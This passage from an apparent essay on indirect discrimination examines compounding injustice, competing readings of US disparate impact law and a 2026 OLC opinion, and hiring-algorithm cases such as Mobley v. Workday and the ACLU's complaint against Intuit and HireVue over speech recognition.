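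Calling something discrimination doesn't prove it is unjust. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, points out that a group may lose out on one benefit while the overall distribution is just. He also objects that group averages don't show how well individuals within each group are doing. If unequal results are unjust in themselves, making the better-off group worse off would be an improvement in one respect even if it helped nobody.

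### Compounding injustice

In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2017) offers a different explanation of why unintended discrimination can be wrong. She took the idea from a 1969 court ruling against a seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs by carrying the effects of past discrimination into the present.

To compound an injustice in Hellman's sense, a person must make the harm from an earlier injustice worse and must treat that injustice or its effects as a reason for what they do. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, explains this with Hellman's examples. A life insurer finds that women who have suffered domestic abuse die younger, and charges them more. This makes the harm of the abuse worse, and the abuse is the insurer's reason for charging more. Someone who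 opens a shop near a competitor struggling after a robbery may also make the harm of the robbery worse, but compounds the injustice only if the competitor's troubles are a reason for opening there.

Compounding an injustice is a reason against an act, but a stronger reason can outweigh it. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) distinguishes the duty not to compound injustice from two other duties that past injustice may create, a duty to build fairer institutions and a duty to compensate victims. A company that had no part in underfunding the schools might not owe the applicants compensation, but it could still have a duty not to make the damage worse.

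The model plausibly compounds injustice. The state denied the applicants a mathematics course, and the company now denies them a job because they didn't take it. The prediction is also wrong about them, since they could do the job well. Hellman notes that past injustice sometimes makes data less accurate, and that improving the accuracy in such cases also helps avoid compounding the injustice. Her principle still applies where the prediction is correct, as the insurer's is. It doesn't cover the manager, who rejects people for being Black and doesn't care which courses they took, so Hellman needs her account of demeaning acts to explain why his conduct is wrong.

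It is less clear that a company can take the effects of an injustice "as a reason" if nobody there knows that the model uses school courses. Perhaps acting on a score that depends on those courses is enough. If Hellman requires more than that, a company with an opaque model could avoid committing the wrong by not learning what the model uses.

Eidelson's main objection is that compounding may not be a separate wrong. Women who have suffered abuse are already badly off through no fault of their own, and that alone is a reason not to burden them further. That reason applies equally to a woman with the same injuries from a storm. The insurer also seems to treat domestic abuse as just another statistic, which suggests that it finds the abuse acceptable. Eidelson thinks these two concerns already explain everything that the idea of compounding injustice is meant to explain.

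He also supports this with the case of a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice but loses an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates. The generalisation reflects injustice to other people, so the decision doesn't make any earlier injustice to her worse. The decision still seems wrong in much the same way. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, has a related suspicion that some of the appeal of the duty not to compound injustice comes from a different duty.

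The immigrant's case shows that there must be some wrong other than compounding injustice, but Hellman can accept that. The two injured women are a better test. If the insurer has more reason to spare the victim of abuse than the victim of the storm, then injustice matters in a way that misfortune doesn't. It is hard to be confident that it does, since the women are equally ill and equally innocent.

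Eidelson would rather focus on the pattern of inequality itself. When race is linked to skill, employers start to use race as a sign of it. Black workers who expect to be turned down then have less reason to train, which strengthens the link. This cycle would be just as harmful if the pattern had arisen innocently, and an accurate model could make it worse. His argument therefore doesn't depend on anyone being at fault today or on a past injustice.

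But Eidelson's argument is about society, and he says it doesn't centre on a personal wrong to anyone. Suppose the company rejects the twenty applicants and hires twenty other Black people who did take advanced mathematics. The racial pattern in its workforce is no worse than if it had hired the original twenty. The rejected applicants could still reasonably complain that the state refused to teach them mathematics and the company then held that against them. Hellman's account explains that complaint better than Eidelson's.

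## Should the law forbid effects that nobody intended?

The twenty applicants may have a fair complaint, but that doesn't mean a court should hear it. American employment law would let them bring a disparate impact claim, using the three-step test that grew out of Griggs and that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. Lawyers still disagree about what such claims are for. In 2026 the federal government adopted a view of their purpose that would rule out most claims about unintended effects.

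On one view, the evidence reading, a disparity is a clue to a hidden motive. An employer who wants to keep Black people out will rarely write that down, but may adopt a test that most of them fail. If the test has nothing to do with the job, a wish to exclude them is a likely explanation. On this reading, the law forbids the effect to catch people who would otherwise get away with intentional discrimination.

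On the other view, the barrier reading, the law removes unjustified obstacles whatever their origin. Duke Power's diploma rule kept Black workers out of better jobs whether or not a manager wanted that. The legal philosopher Tarunabh Khaitan argues more generally in *A Theory of Discrimination Law* (2015) that discrimination law exists to reduce the lasting and substantial disadvantage of some groups relative to others. A rule against indirect discrimination can serve that aim even when nobody is to blame, just as a building code can require ramps even when the architect has done nothing wrong.

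### Which reading fits the statute?

The law professor Richard Primus set out both readings in *Equal Protection and Disparate Impact* (2003) and explained why the choice between them matters under the Constitution. Hardly anyone doubts that Congress may look for intentional discrimination, so a statute that does only this is easy to defend. A statute meant to break up inherited racial hierarchies is harder to defend because its purpose refers to race, and the Supreme Court has become steadily more suspicious of such purposes.

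Justice Antonin Scalia raised the same problem in Ricci, the 2009 case in which New Haven threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. He agreed with the majority that the city had broken Title VII, but wrote separately that disparate impact law places "a racial thumb on the scales" because it makes employers look at the racial results of their policies and act on them. He considered whether the law could survive as "an evidentiary tool" to "smoke out" disparate treatment, but doubted it because the statute has no defence for an employer who acted in good faith.

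That missing defence is the best argument against the evidence reading. If Congress had wanted only to find bad motives, an employer who could prove a good one should win, but under the 1991 text a good motive is not a defence. The remedies are also evidence against that reading. Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, while someone who wins a disparate impact claim can get back pay and an order to change the practice. This makes sense if the aim is to remove a barrier without punishing anyone for it.

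The two readings also differ on who can sue. A hidden motive can be directed at anybody, so the evidence reading protects white people and men as much as anyone else. Khaitan's version is about groups that are worse off, and Primus wrote in 2003 that Title VII did not in fact allow disparate impact claims by historically dominant groups. A statute that explicitly barred those claims would be very hard to defend in the current Supreme Court.

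### A model has no motive to expose

On the evidence reading, a disparity in a model's decisions can only be evidence of what people intended. The company that rejected the twenty applicants for lacking advanced mathematics could truthfully give the innocent explanation that its engineers never knew, and it would win even though the applicants could do the job. Nearly every company that trains a model on old records could say the same, so disparate impact claims would become much weaker just as more employers came to rely on machine learning.

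The evidence reading would still catch a manager who masks discrimination by choosing biased data. It might also catch a company that learns of an equally good model with less unequal results but refuses to switch, even though switching would cost nothing. That refusal makes it reasonable to ask whether the company wants the unequal results.

On the barrier reading, the engineers' ignorance doesn't matter. A court would ask whether having taken advanced mathematics helps predict who does the work well. If it doesn't, the company has to stop using it. If it does, the company can keep using it unless the applicants find a less discriminatory alternative. A model that relies on an accurate and useful proxy with no good substitute would therefore be allowed, even if it produces a disparity.

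### The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch on what the law requires. In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, the chair of the EEOC, asked it whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. On 9 June the Office answered that they were not. It objected that the EEOC's guidelines allow liability for "disparate effects alone, without regard to an employer's likely intent".

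Opponents of liability for unintended effects argue that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results, as the Supreme Court held in Washington v. Davis and Personnel Administrator v. Feeney. Nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group. An employer who is liable for such impacts will be tempted to adjust its decisions until the racial numbers look right, as New Haven did, and that is itself racial discrimination. The government may not push private companies into discrimination that would be unlawful for the government itself. On this view, the statute is constitutional only if it is read as a way to find practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

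Two other Supreme Court decisions carry much of the weight. In Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities (2015), the Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but warned of "serious constitutional questions" if a statistical disparity were enough for liability. In Louisiana v. Callais (2026), it held that a section of the Voting Rights Act that Congress had amended to reach discriminatory results "imposes liability only when the circumstances give rise to a strong inference" of intentional discrimination. The opinion proposes to do the same to Title VII, with three limits on liability:

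1. The employer's justification need only be reasonable. Aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements are presumptively related to the job, and only a practice with "no plausible job-relatedness" can be unlawful.
2. The claimant must show that the particular practice caused the disparity, and not some outside factor or another of the employer's practices.
3. The claimant must prove that an alternative exists that has less impact and works equally well, taking its cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is open to reasonable debate, the employer wins.

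The twenty applicants would struggle at every step. A court would presume that a requirement for school mathematics was related to the job, because it resembles a requirement for a diploma. The company would say that underfunded schools caused the disparity. Any replacement model would cost money to build and test, and experts could argue about whether it was as accurate.

The opinion is hard to reconcile with Griggs. Its list of presumptively acceptable requirements includes diplomas and aptitude tests, the two kinds of requirement that the Court struck down in that case. The Court's decision did not rest on a suspicion of intentional discrimination, although the Office of Legal Counsel replies that the case involved at least a serious risk of it, pointing to Duke Power's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests. The Office of Legal Counsel also cites Burger's use of Aesop's fable, in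 which a host offers food in a vessel the guest can't drink from. It notes that the host did this on purpose, but Burger's point was that the vessel should be one that everybody can use.

The limit on alternatives also has a weak legal basis. The idea that an alternative must match the original in cost comes from Wards Cove and from an earlier opinion that only four justices joined. In 1991 Congress told courts to define an "alternative employment practice" by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided Wards Cove.

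The worry about incentives is more serious. An employer that finds a gap between groups can replace the test with a better one, study whether the test predicts performance, or quietly adjust the results. A study can be expensive, and a small company might find it cheaper to adjust the results. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for one kind of study under the EEOC's guidelines. But Title VII also forbids adjusting the results, and New Haven was found liable for discarding the results of a promotion test. Simpler rules for these studies would reduce the temptation without presuming that job requirements are fine when nobody has studied them.

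Under the opinion, claimants may still use statistics, along with other facts, to support an inference of intentional discrimination. The opinion does not address age discrimination, because age classifications are less constitutionally suspect than racial ones.

### Replies from former officials and the states

On 1 July a group of former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, called the opinion "legally flawed". *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Husch Blackwell, summarizes their arguments. They say that Title VII has never been only about motive, citing its "tend to deprive" clause. They add that the Supreme Court has applied the rules on treatment and impact side by side for decades, and that no other justice joined the Scalia concurrence in Ricci on which the opinion relies. In their view Callais, a case about drawing electoral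 districts by race, gives courts little guidance on hiring tests.

They also object that the opinion offers no evidence that disparate impact law pushes employers into racial decisions. This is partly fair. Ricci shows that it can happen, but one city's decision doesn't show how often employers respond this way, or how often they drop a useless test instead.

The former officials' strongest argument is that presuming a practice is job-related shifts to the worker a burden of proof that Congress placed on the employer in 1991. They warn that employers would have little reason to check automated hiring tools at all, because disparate impact is "one of the few legal guardrails" that make them do so.

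In *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, fourteen State Attorneys General defend disparate impact on both readings. They write that looking at effects removes unjustified barriers and can also "smoke out well-disguised intentional discrimination" or unconscious prejudice. Including unconscious prejudice makes their evidence reading broader than the Office of Legal Counsel's. It would cover a model that has learned a recruiter's unnoticed bias, but not one that disadvantages a group because the group was rare in its training data.

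### What has changed, and what hasn't

The opinion followed a series of changes that began with Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025. The order, as quoted by the Justice Department, says disparate impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ. That overstates the law, since a disparity only gets a claimant past the first of three steps. The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop using disparate impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*.

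Other departments have since changed their own rules, including Transportation (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026) and Education (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The EEOC's selection guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, may be next. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review.

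| Measure | Date | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14281 | 23 April 2025 | Directs federal agencies to drop disparate impact from enforcement; changes no statute |
| Justice Department's Title VI rule | 10 December 2025 | Removes disparate impact from the department's rules for organisations that receive federal money |
| Transportation and Education Departments' rules | June and July 2026 | Withdraw those departments' own disparate impact rules |
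| Federal credit rule | In force since 21 July 2026 | Removes disparate impact from the federal regulation on equal credit |
| Housing department's (HUD's) repeal | Proposed | Would remove the housing regulation, but not the claims that Inclusive Communities allows |
| Federal Trade Commission's statement on AI accuracy | 7 August 2026, proposed | Would give the agency's view of its own statute; can't amend Title VII |
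| EEOC's selection guidelines | Adopted 1978; rescission under White House review in October 2026 | Stand until the EEOC completes the rescission |
| Title VII | 1964, amended 1991 | Unchanged; workers can still bring disparate impact claims |

The last row matters most to an employer. An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel guides the executive branch but does not bind courts, and a later administration can withdraw it. Courts also do not have to accept an agency's interpretation of a statute. The Office of Legal Counsel cites a 2024 Supreme Court decision on this point against the EEOC's guidelines, but the decision applies equally to the Office's own interpretation.

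The change in enforcement still has practical consequences. A private claimant must find a lawyer and pay for experts, whereas the EEOC could investigate an employer itself. The agency has also withdrawn guidance that employers relied on. It withdrew its advice on voluntary affirmative action in June, and *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports the withdrawal of its 2012 advice on applicants with criminal records. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers to expect defendants to try the Justice Department's arguments in court. If the Supreme Court accepted them, the meaning of Title VII would change without Congress amending it.

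### State law

States have their own discrimination statutes, which federal agencies can't rewrite, and several now regulate hiring software directly. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. California has rules too, and Holland & Hart's *California’s AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* warns that the state may treat a software vendor as the employer's agent. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

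The Connecticut rule prevents an employer from avoiding liability by blaming the software, but the claimant still needs legal grounds for a claim, so the rule wouldn't settle the dispute between the two readings. Where state law covers unintended effects, the rule makes a claim based on them harder for the employer to defeat.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias every year and to publish the results, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. If employers obey it, the law produces the information a claimant would need, but a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement.

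A change in federal enforcement does not affect state laws, but the constitutional argument could, because the Fourteenth Amendment binds states directly. If a federal statute is unconstitutional because it makes employers monitor their racial numbers, a state statute that does the same is open to the same challenge.

### Europe and Britain

European and British law come much closer to the barrier reading. In a 2015 case, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an electricity company, CHEZ, that had put its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town. Elsewhere it put them at about 1.7 metres, where customers could read them. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The Court explained that a measure introduced for reasons related to ethnic origin would be direct discrimination, but that indirect discrimination does not require any such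 reason. Without one, the measure's legality would depend on whether the company needed to go so far to prevent tampering.

The British decision that bears most closely on opaque models is Essop v Home Office (2017), a case about a promotion test. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, required staff to pass a skills test before promotion. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the rate for white candidates, and older candidates also did much worse than younger ones. Nobody could explain why, and the UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to. They had to show only that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves. The employer could then try to justify the test. Lady Hale wrote that indirect discrimination law deals with "hidden barriers" that are not easy to anticipate or spot.

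An applicant could use the same reasoning to challenge a model. She would need to show that it rejects more people like her, but not which of its thousands of inputs is responsible. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's causation test, an employer could argue that her claim fails because the responsible input is unknown.

British law also requires a stronger justification. Saving money is not enough on its own to meet its proportionality test, whereas under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII, an employer may reject a fairer alternative simply because it costs more.

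In Britain, intent has a small effect on the remedy. If an employment tribunal finds that an employer discriminated indirectly but unintentionally, it must consider a declaration or a recommendation before it orders compensation. So Britain, like the United States, forbids some unintended effects without treating the employer like someone who acted from prejudice. This seems the right answer to the complaint that liability without intent is unfair to well-meaning employers. They have reason to object to being accused of prejudice, but much less reason to object to being ordered to stop using a test that serves no purpose.

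### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American test of these ideas is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer had turned him down, often within minutes. Workday denies wrongdoing. The company told Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". This defence of unawareness doesn't answer a claim about effects.

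The court dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue, according to Mondaq's *Recent cases highlight the legality uncertainty and challenges*. If American law forbade only intentional discrimination, the lawsuit would have ended with that dismissal.

Workday was not the employer that rejected Mobley, so the court also had to decide whether he could sue it. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court refused to call Workday an employment agency, because it does not recruit candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent, because they had plausibly given its software their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. A vendor whose software only sorted applications into folders would have a better defence.

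In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. Mobley later added three plaintiffs, claims of sex discrimination and claims under California's employment statute. On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let the California claims go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its headquarters in California. The state's law could therefore apply even to applicants who live and seek jobs elsewhere. Lin also accepted a new allegation that the software uses gaps for medical leave as a proxy for disability, but dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the court had not given permission to add it.

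About 15,000 people have joined the age claim, according to Mills. In November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group, which would leave each member to sue alone. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether the software discriminates.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion could affect the race and sex claims under Title VII if the court found its reasoning persuasive. It expressly does not cover the age claim, which involves 15,000 people. But under the age statute, employers can defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing business necessity. Two federal appeals courts, though not the one that covers California, have also held that the statute doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims.

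### Is the problem too little law or too little information?

Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that existing disparate impact law suits algorithms better than it suits people, and that claimants lose mainly because they can't get the data. They reject the view, held by many legal scholars, that it can't cope with algorithms and that legislators need to write new law.

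Their argument starts from how hard it is to sue over human decisions. In Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011), women who worked for Wal-Mart complained about pay and promotion, but thousands of managers had made the decisions in different ways. The Supreme Court held that the women had not identified a common practice that linked their claims. A model is by nature a common practice because it applies the same criteria to everyone. An expert can also run it again on altered applications or compare it with a retrained version. The court in Mobley called Workday's recommendation system a "unified policy" when it let the age claim proceed collectively.

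The first step of a claim also doesn't require anyone to understand how the model works. Courts can compare its results without seeing inside it, just as they have always been able to compare a hiring manager's decisions without seeing inside the manager's mind. Kim and Eisler add that opacity should hurt the employer at the second step, because a company that can't explain its model will find it hard to show why the job requires it.

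Yet few of these claims have succeeded. Kim and Eisler attribute this to how little applicants know. Applicants often don't know that software assessed them, and those who suspect it see only their own results. Suppose a model selects 10% of one group and 8% of another, which is exactly at the four-fifths threshold. A claimant would need the results of about 3,200 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of statistical significance. Mobley knew only the results of his own hundred or so applications.

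The Mobley case strongly supports this diagnosis. In an order of 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the plaintiffs two of the things they needed most, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday could keep its own bias tests secret, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. It did not lose this protection by telling customers in a fact sheet that it tests for bias. Workday also didn't have to produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to demand the data from them. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

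The plaintiffs did get Workday's EEO-1 reports, the annual forms in which larger employers give the EEOC the race and sex of their workers by job type. Workday uses its own hiring tools, so Beeler thought the reports could show whether the company knew about possible disparities.

Kim and Eisler propose three remedies for the lack of information. Testers could send made-up applications, as civil rights groups have long done with landlords. Employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms could report their results by group, on a form like the EEO-1. Regulators could have a right to see a model's overall results but not its source code.

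These would help, though testers are less useful for disparate impact than Kim and Eisler suggest. A pair of made-up résumés shows how the model responds to whatever the tester changed. An impact claim also depends on how features such as medical leave or school courses are distributed among real applicants, and only real results show that. Reports also need more detail than overall figures provide. Sellers mentions Stanford research in which a hiring tool could pass an audit on its overall figures and still systematically screen out Black applicants.

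Federal policy is moving the other way. On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted 2-1 to propose ending the EEO-1 reports, which it has collected since 1966. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, report Lucas's argument that the forms may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify their workforce. This argument extends the Office of Legal Counsel's worry about incentives to data collection. But ending the collection would also make intentional discrimination harder to find, and finding it is the purpose that the evidence reading leaves for disparate impact law.

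Some claimants have begun to challenge the secrecy. In January 2026, job applicants filed suit in California against Eightfold AI, which ranks candidates for large employers. They allege that it compiled hidden reports on them without giving them a chance to correct mistakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Because the claim rests on consumer credit reporting law, the applicants don't have to show that the rankings were biased. Yang, the former EEOC chair, is one of their lawyers, according to the National Law Review.

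Kim and Eisler are persuasive about the cases that never reach a court, but they underrate the law as an obstacle in those that do. Congress or the courts could change the legal rule that kept Workday's tests secret. More importantly, in their argument about opaque models, they assume that the employer has to justify the model. If a court adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's presumption, a company could say that its score was a reasonable way to choose among thousands of applicants, and even a claimant with perfect data would lose. Under present law, too, a disparity revealed by better data might still be lawful if it came from an accurate proxy.

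## Is an accidental gap in speech recognition discrimination?

Most disputes about hiring software concern models that choose between people. A speech recogniser only transcribes what people say, but it transcribes some people less accurately than others. In the 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, commercial recognisers made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. Whether such a gap is discrimination depends largely on how people use the transcript and what the maker knew.

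A claim of disparate treatment would usually fail. A recogniser receives sound with no label for the speaker's race, and nothing suggests that any developer wanted the gap. Calling dialect a proxy for race doesn't help under the strict British test. That test requires everyone the criterion disadvantages to have the protected trait, and recognisers also mishear white people who stutter and immigrants from dozens of countries. The claim would be much stronger if managers had told staff to discard recordings of African American English (AAE) because they didn't want Black customers.

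### A phone assistant and a scored interview

Disparate impact law doesn't require a motive, but it applies only in settings that a statute covers, and the practice must have harmed someone. Suppose a woman asks her phone to send her sister a message, and the assistant gets it wrong twice, so she types it. She has a reasonable complaint about the product, but American race discrimination law offers her almost no remedy. Title VII covers employment. The part of the Civil Rights Act on businesses open to the public covers places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, and a much older statute on the equal right to make contracts covers only intentional discrimination. She would have a stronger claim in Britain or the European Union, where the ban on indirect race discrimination also covers goods and services offered to the public, though the maker could still try to justify the gap.

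Now suppose an employer buys the same recogniser to transcribe video interviews, and a second program scores the transcripts. The program looks for ten terms that a good answer should contain. Two equally good applicants both say all ten, but the recogniser gets 10% of words wrong for one and 20% for the other. If q is the share of words it gets right, and its errors are independent of each other, the chance that at least eight of the ten terms survive is

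45q⁸(1 − q)² + 10q⁹(1 − q) + q¹⁰.

This gives 93% for the first applicant and 68% for the second. The table shows the result for this pass mark and two others.

| Terms needed to pass | Chance of passing with 10% errors | Chance of passing with 20% errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | Over 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.99 |
| 8 of 10 | 93.0% | 67.8% | 0.73 |
| 10 of 10 | 34.9% | 10.7% | 0.31 |

The error rates are the same in every row, but the disparity ranges from trivial to enormous. A real scoring program would be more complicated and might handle errors better. Still, to win, a rejected applicant needs evidence of how the errors affected scores, not just a published error rate.

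The effect also depends on which words the recogniser gets wrong. Markl and Lai, in *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition*, point out that readers can often work out the right word from the context, but that confusing "can" with "can't" could be quite disruptive. They ran 13 audio diaries from the Edinburgh area through Google's recogniser. Among the six speakers of Scottish English, the word error rate ranged from 21% to 89%. The man with the highest rate used Scots words and made many false starts, so accent alone doesn't explain his error rate. They also warn that even small recognition errors could do real harm in automatically scored video interviews.

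If the applicant proves a disparity, the employer has to show that the score is related to the job. A call centre might argue that customers need to understand its staff, but a speech recogniser's errors on an accent are weak evidence that customers would struggle to understand that accent.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint against Intuit, which makes tax software, and HireVue, which sells a video interview platform. It filed on behalf of a woman it calls D.K., who is Pawnee and Deaf and speaks English with a deaf accent. The allegations in the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) begin several years before the interview.

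D.K. joined Intuit in late 2019 to answer customers' tax questions, and customers rated her highly. Intuit also used software to transcribe calls and measure how closely staff followed their scripts. D.K. got a low score, and she and her manager realised the software was missing words because of her accent. Her supervisors told her nothing could be done about the measure. Intuit then moved her from phone calls to text chat. In 2021 it promoted her to advise a team of about 400 tax associates.

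In 2023 she warned the chair of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue interviews might exclude disabled applicants, but she never heard of any action. The next year she applied for promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit asked her to record answers to about a dozen questions on HireVue's platform. She asked for live captions typed by a person. Intuit told her to turn on the platform's subtitles instead. She found no such option and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions, which made mistakes. Intuit rejected her in August 2024. In September she received an email with advice to give more concise and direct answers and to "practice active listening".

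The ACLU says HireVue's platform can transcribe an applicant's answers, interpret the transcript with a second AI system, and score the result with a third. The ACLU also cites a study in which speech recognisers got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. If D.K.'s transcript was that bad, the scoring system would have had little accurate information to score.

HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that Intuit had not used an AI-based HireVue assessment. Intuit also denied the allegations and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

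If Friedman is right, the claim that a speech recogniser lowered D.K.'s interview score fails. The complaint contains no transcript or score from the interview. D.K. inferred from the email's return address and generic wording that HireVue's software had written the feedback. Her claim about captions would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on how her answers were scored.

The captions also show how a recogniser can harm people unequally without making more errors for one group of speakers. D.K.'s browser was transcribing the recorded interviewer and would have made the same mistakes for any applicant, but a hearing applicant could ignore them.

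Bussing reports in *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?* that, as of April 2026, the complaint was still with the agency, which does not make its process public. Bussing expects a settlement. In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) asked California's civil rights agency to investigate another vendor, Criteria. That complaint is mainly about a test of emotional intelligence that resembles diagnostic tests for autism, but it also raises the concern that AI for video interviews works worse for disabled applicants, people with accents, and Black, Latine and Indigenous speakers.

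### What disability law adds

D.K.'s race claim is partly an ordinary disparate impact claim. To win it, she would need evidence that the technology disadvantages a racial group, and there may be very few Indigenous applicants to count. The federal government has also stopped pursuing such claims under Title VII.

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) gives her easier routes. Unless a test is job-related and necessary, an employer may not use it if it screens out an individual with a disability, so one person's experience can be enough for a claim. Employers must also choose and give tests so that they measure an applicant's skills and not her impaired hearing or speech, unless the test is meant to measure hearing or speech.

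Most importantly, employers must make reasonable accommodations, which are changes to the usual procedure that allow a disabled person to compete or work. An employer that refuses one without showing undue hardship has discriminated, whatever its motive. D.K. therefore needs to prove that she asked for captions that would have helped, that the request was reasonable, and that Intuit didn't provide an effective substitute. She doesn't need to prove that HireVue's software is worse for deaf people in general.

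An AAE speaker has no such right. If she asks the employer to have a person transcribe her interview, the employer can refuse, and she would then have to prove a disparate impact. American law has occasionally come close to an accommodation for dialect. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, describe a Michigan case in which schools failed to take account of the dialect of eleven Black children. In 1979 a federal court ordered the school district to help teachers recognise the dialect when teaching the children to read. But the case relied on an education statute that requires schools to help pupils overcome language barriers, and employers have no similar duty.

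A right to accommodation is also limited because applicants usually have to ask for it, which is hard if they don't know how the software works. D.K. knew about the platform because she had worked at Intuit for years. Even so, she was afraid that asking for a different kind of interview might hurt her chances.

### Does an accent count as national origin?

Title VII forbids discrimination based on national origin but doesn't mention accents. An immigrant rejected for a job because of his accent could argue that the accent comes from his national origin, so the rejection is discrimination based on national origin. The employer could reply that it would reject anyone whom customers can't understand. This reply is stronger for a telephone job than for a bookkeeping job.

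An employer that relies on a speech recogniser can't easily give this reply. It knows at most that the software struggled, so the immigrant could answer that nobody had checked whether people could understand him. But if the employer never noticed his accent, he would have trouble showing that his accent was why it rejected him. He would probably have to bring a disparate impact claim and show that the interview disproportionately excludes people of his national origin.

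African American English (AAE) doesn't fit well under national origin, because it developed in the United States and most of its speakers were born there, so a claim about it would be a race claim. For a disparate impact claim, the speaker only has to show that the practice excludes Black applicants from jobs at a higher rate, not that the dialect is itself a racial trait. A disparate treatment claim is harder, because a judge may think that a dialect is different from race and that people can drop it when they want to.

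D.K.'s complaint pleads race and disability but not national origin. Her deaf accent comes from her disability, not from her family's origins. A white applicant with a strong Southern accent would probably have no protected trait to rely on, even if the recogniser misheard him as often.

### Choi and Choi on disrespect

The woman who gave up on her phone assistant may have a moral complaint even though she has no legal one. Choi and Choi (2025) argue in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition* that a gap in speech recognition can be wrong even if nobody intended it.

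Choi and Choi distinguish two meanings of "discriminate". The neutral one is to tell things apart, as every recogniser must do to decide whether a sound belongs to "test" or "text". The other is to treat people wrongly. They think neutral sorting becomes wrongful discrimination when its errors fall systematically on groups that society already looks down on. Teachers and employers have long treated African American English (AAE) as broken English, so a recogniser that can't transcribe it adds to an old disadvantage. This argument applies Hellman's idea of compounding injustice.

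The core of the wrong, on their account, is disrespect. If a recogniser is 95% accurate for speakers of standard dialects and 70% accurate for speakers of AAE, and this gap is "systematic and persistent", it signals that some voices are less worthy of recognition. (They chose the two percentages to illustrate the argument. No test produced them.)

Choi and Choi think that the risk of wrongful discrimination is greatest for obvious traits that people can't change, such as race. It is lower for traits that people could change with difficulty, such as education, and lowest for temporary ones, such as a hoarse voice. Accents fall between the first two groups, because listeners notice them at once and most people can't lose one without great effort. This scale is useful, but it gives too much weight to whether change is possible. People can change their religion, but it would still be wrong to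 make them do so to get a job. Choi and Choi are more convincing when they point out that a speaker who can switch to a standard dialect for the machine still has to make an effort that speakers of that dialect don't.

They then describe three burdens that a plain error rate leaves out.

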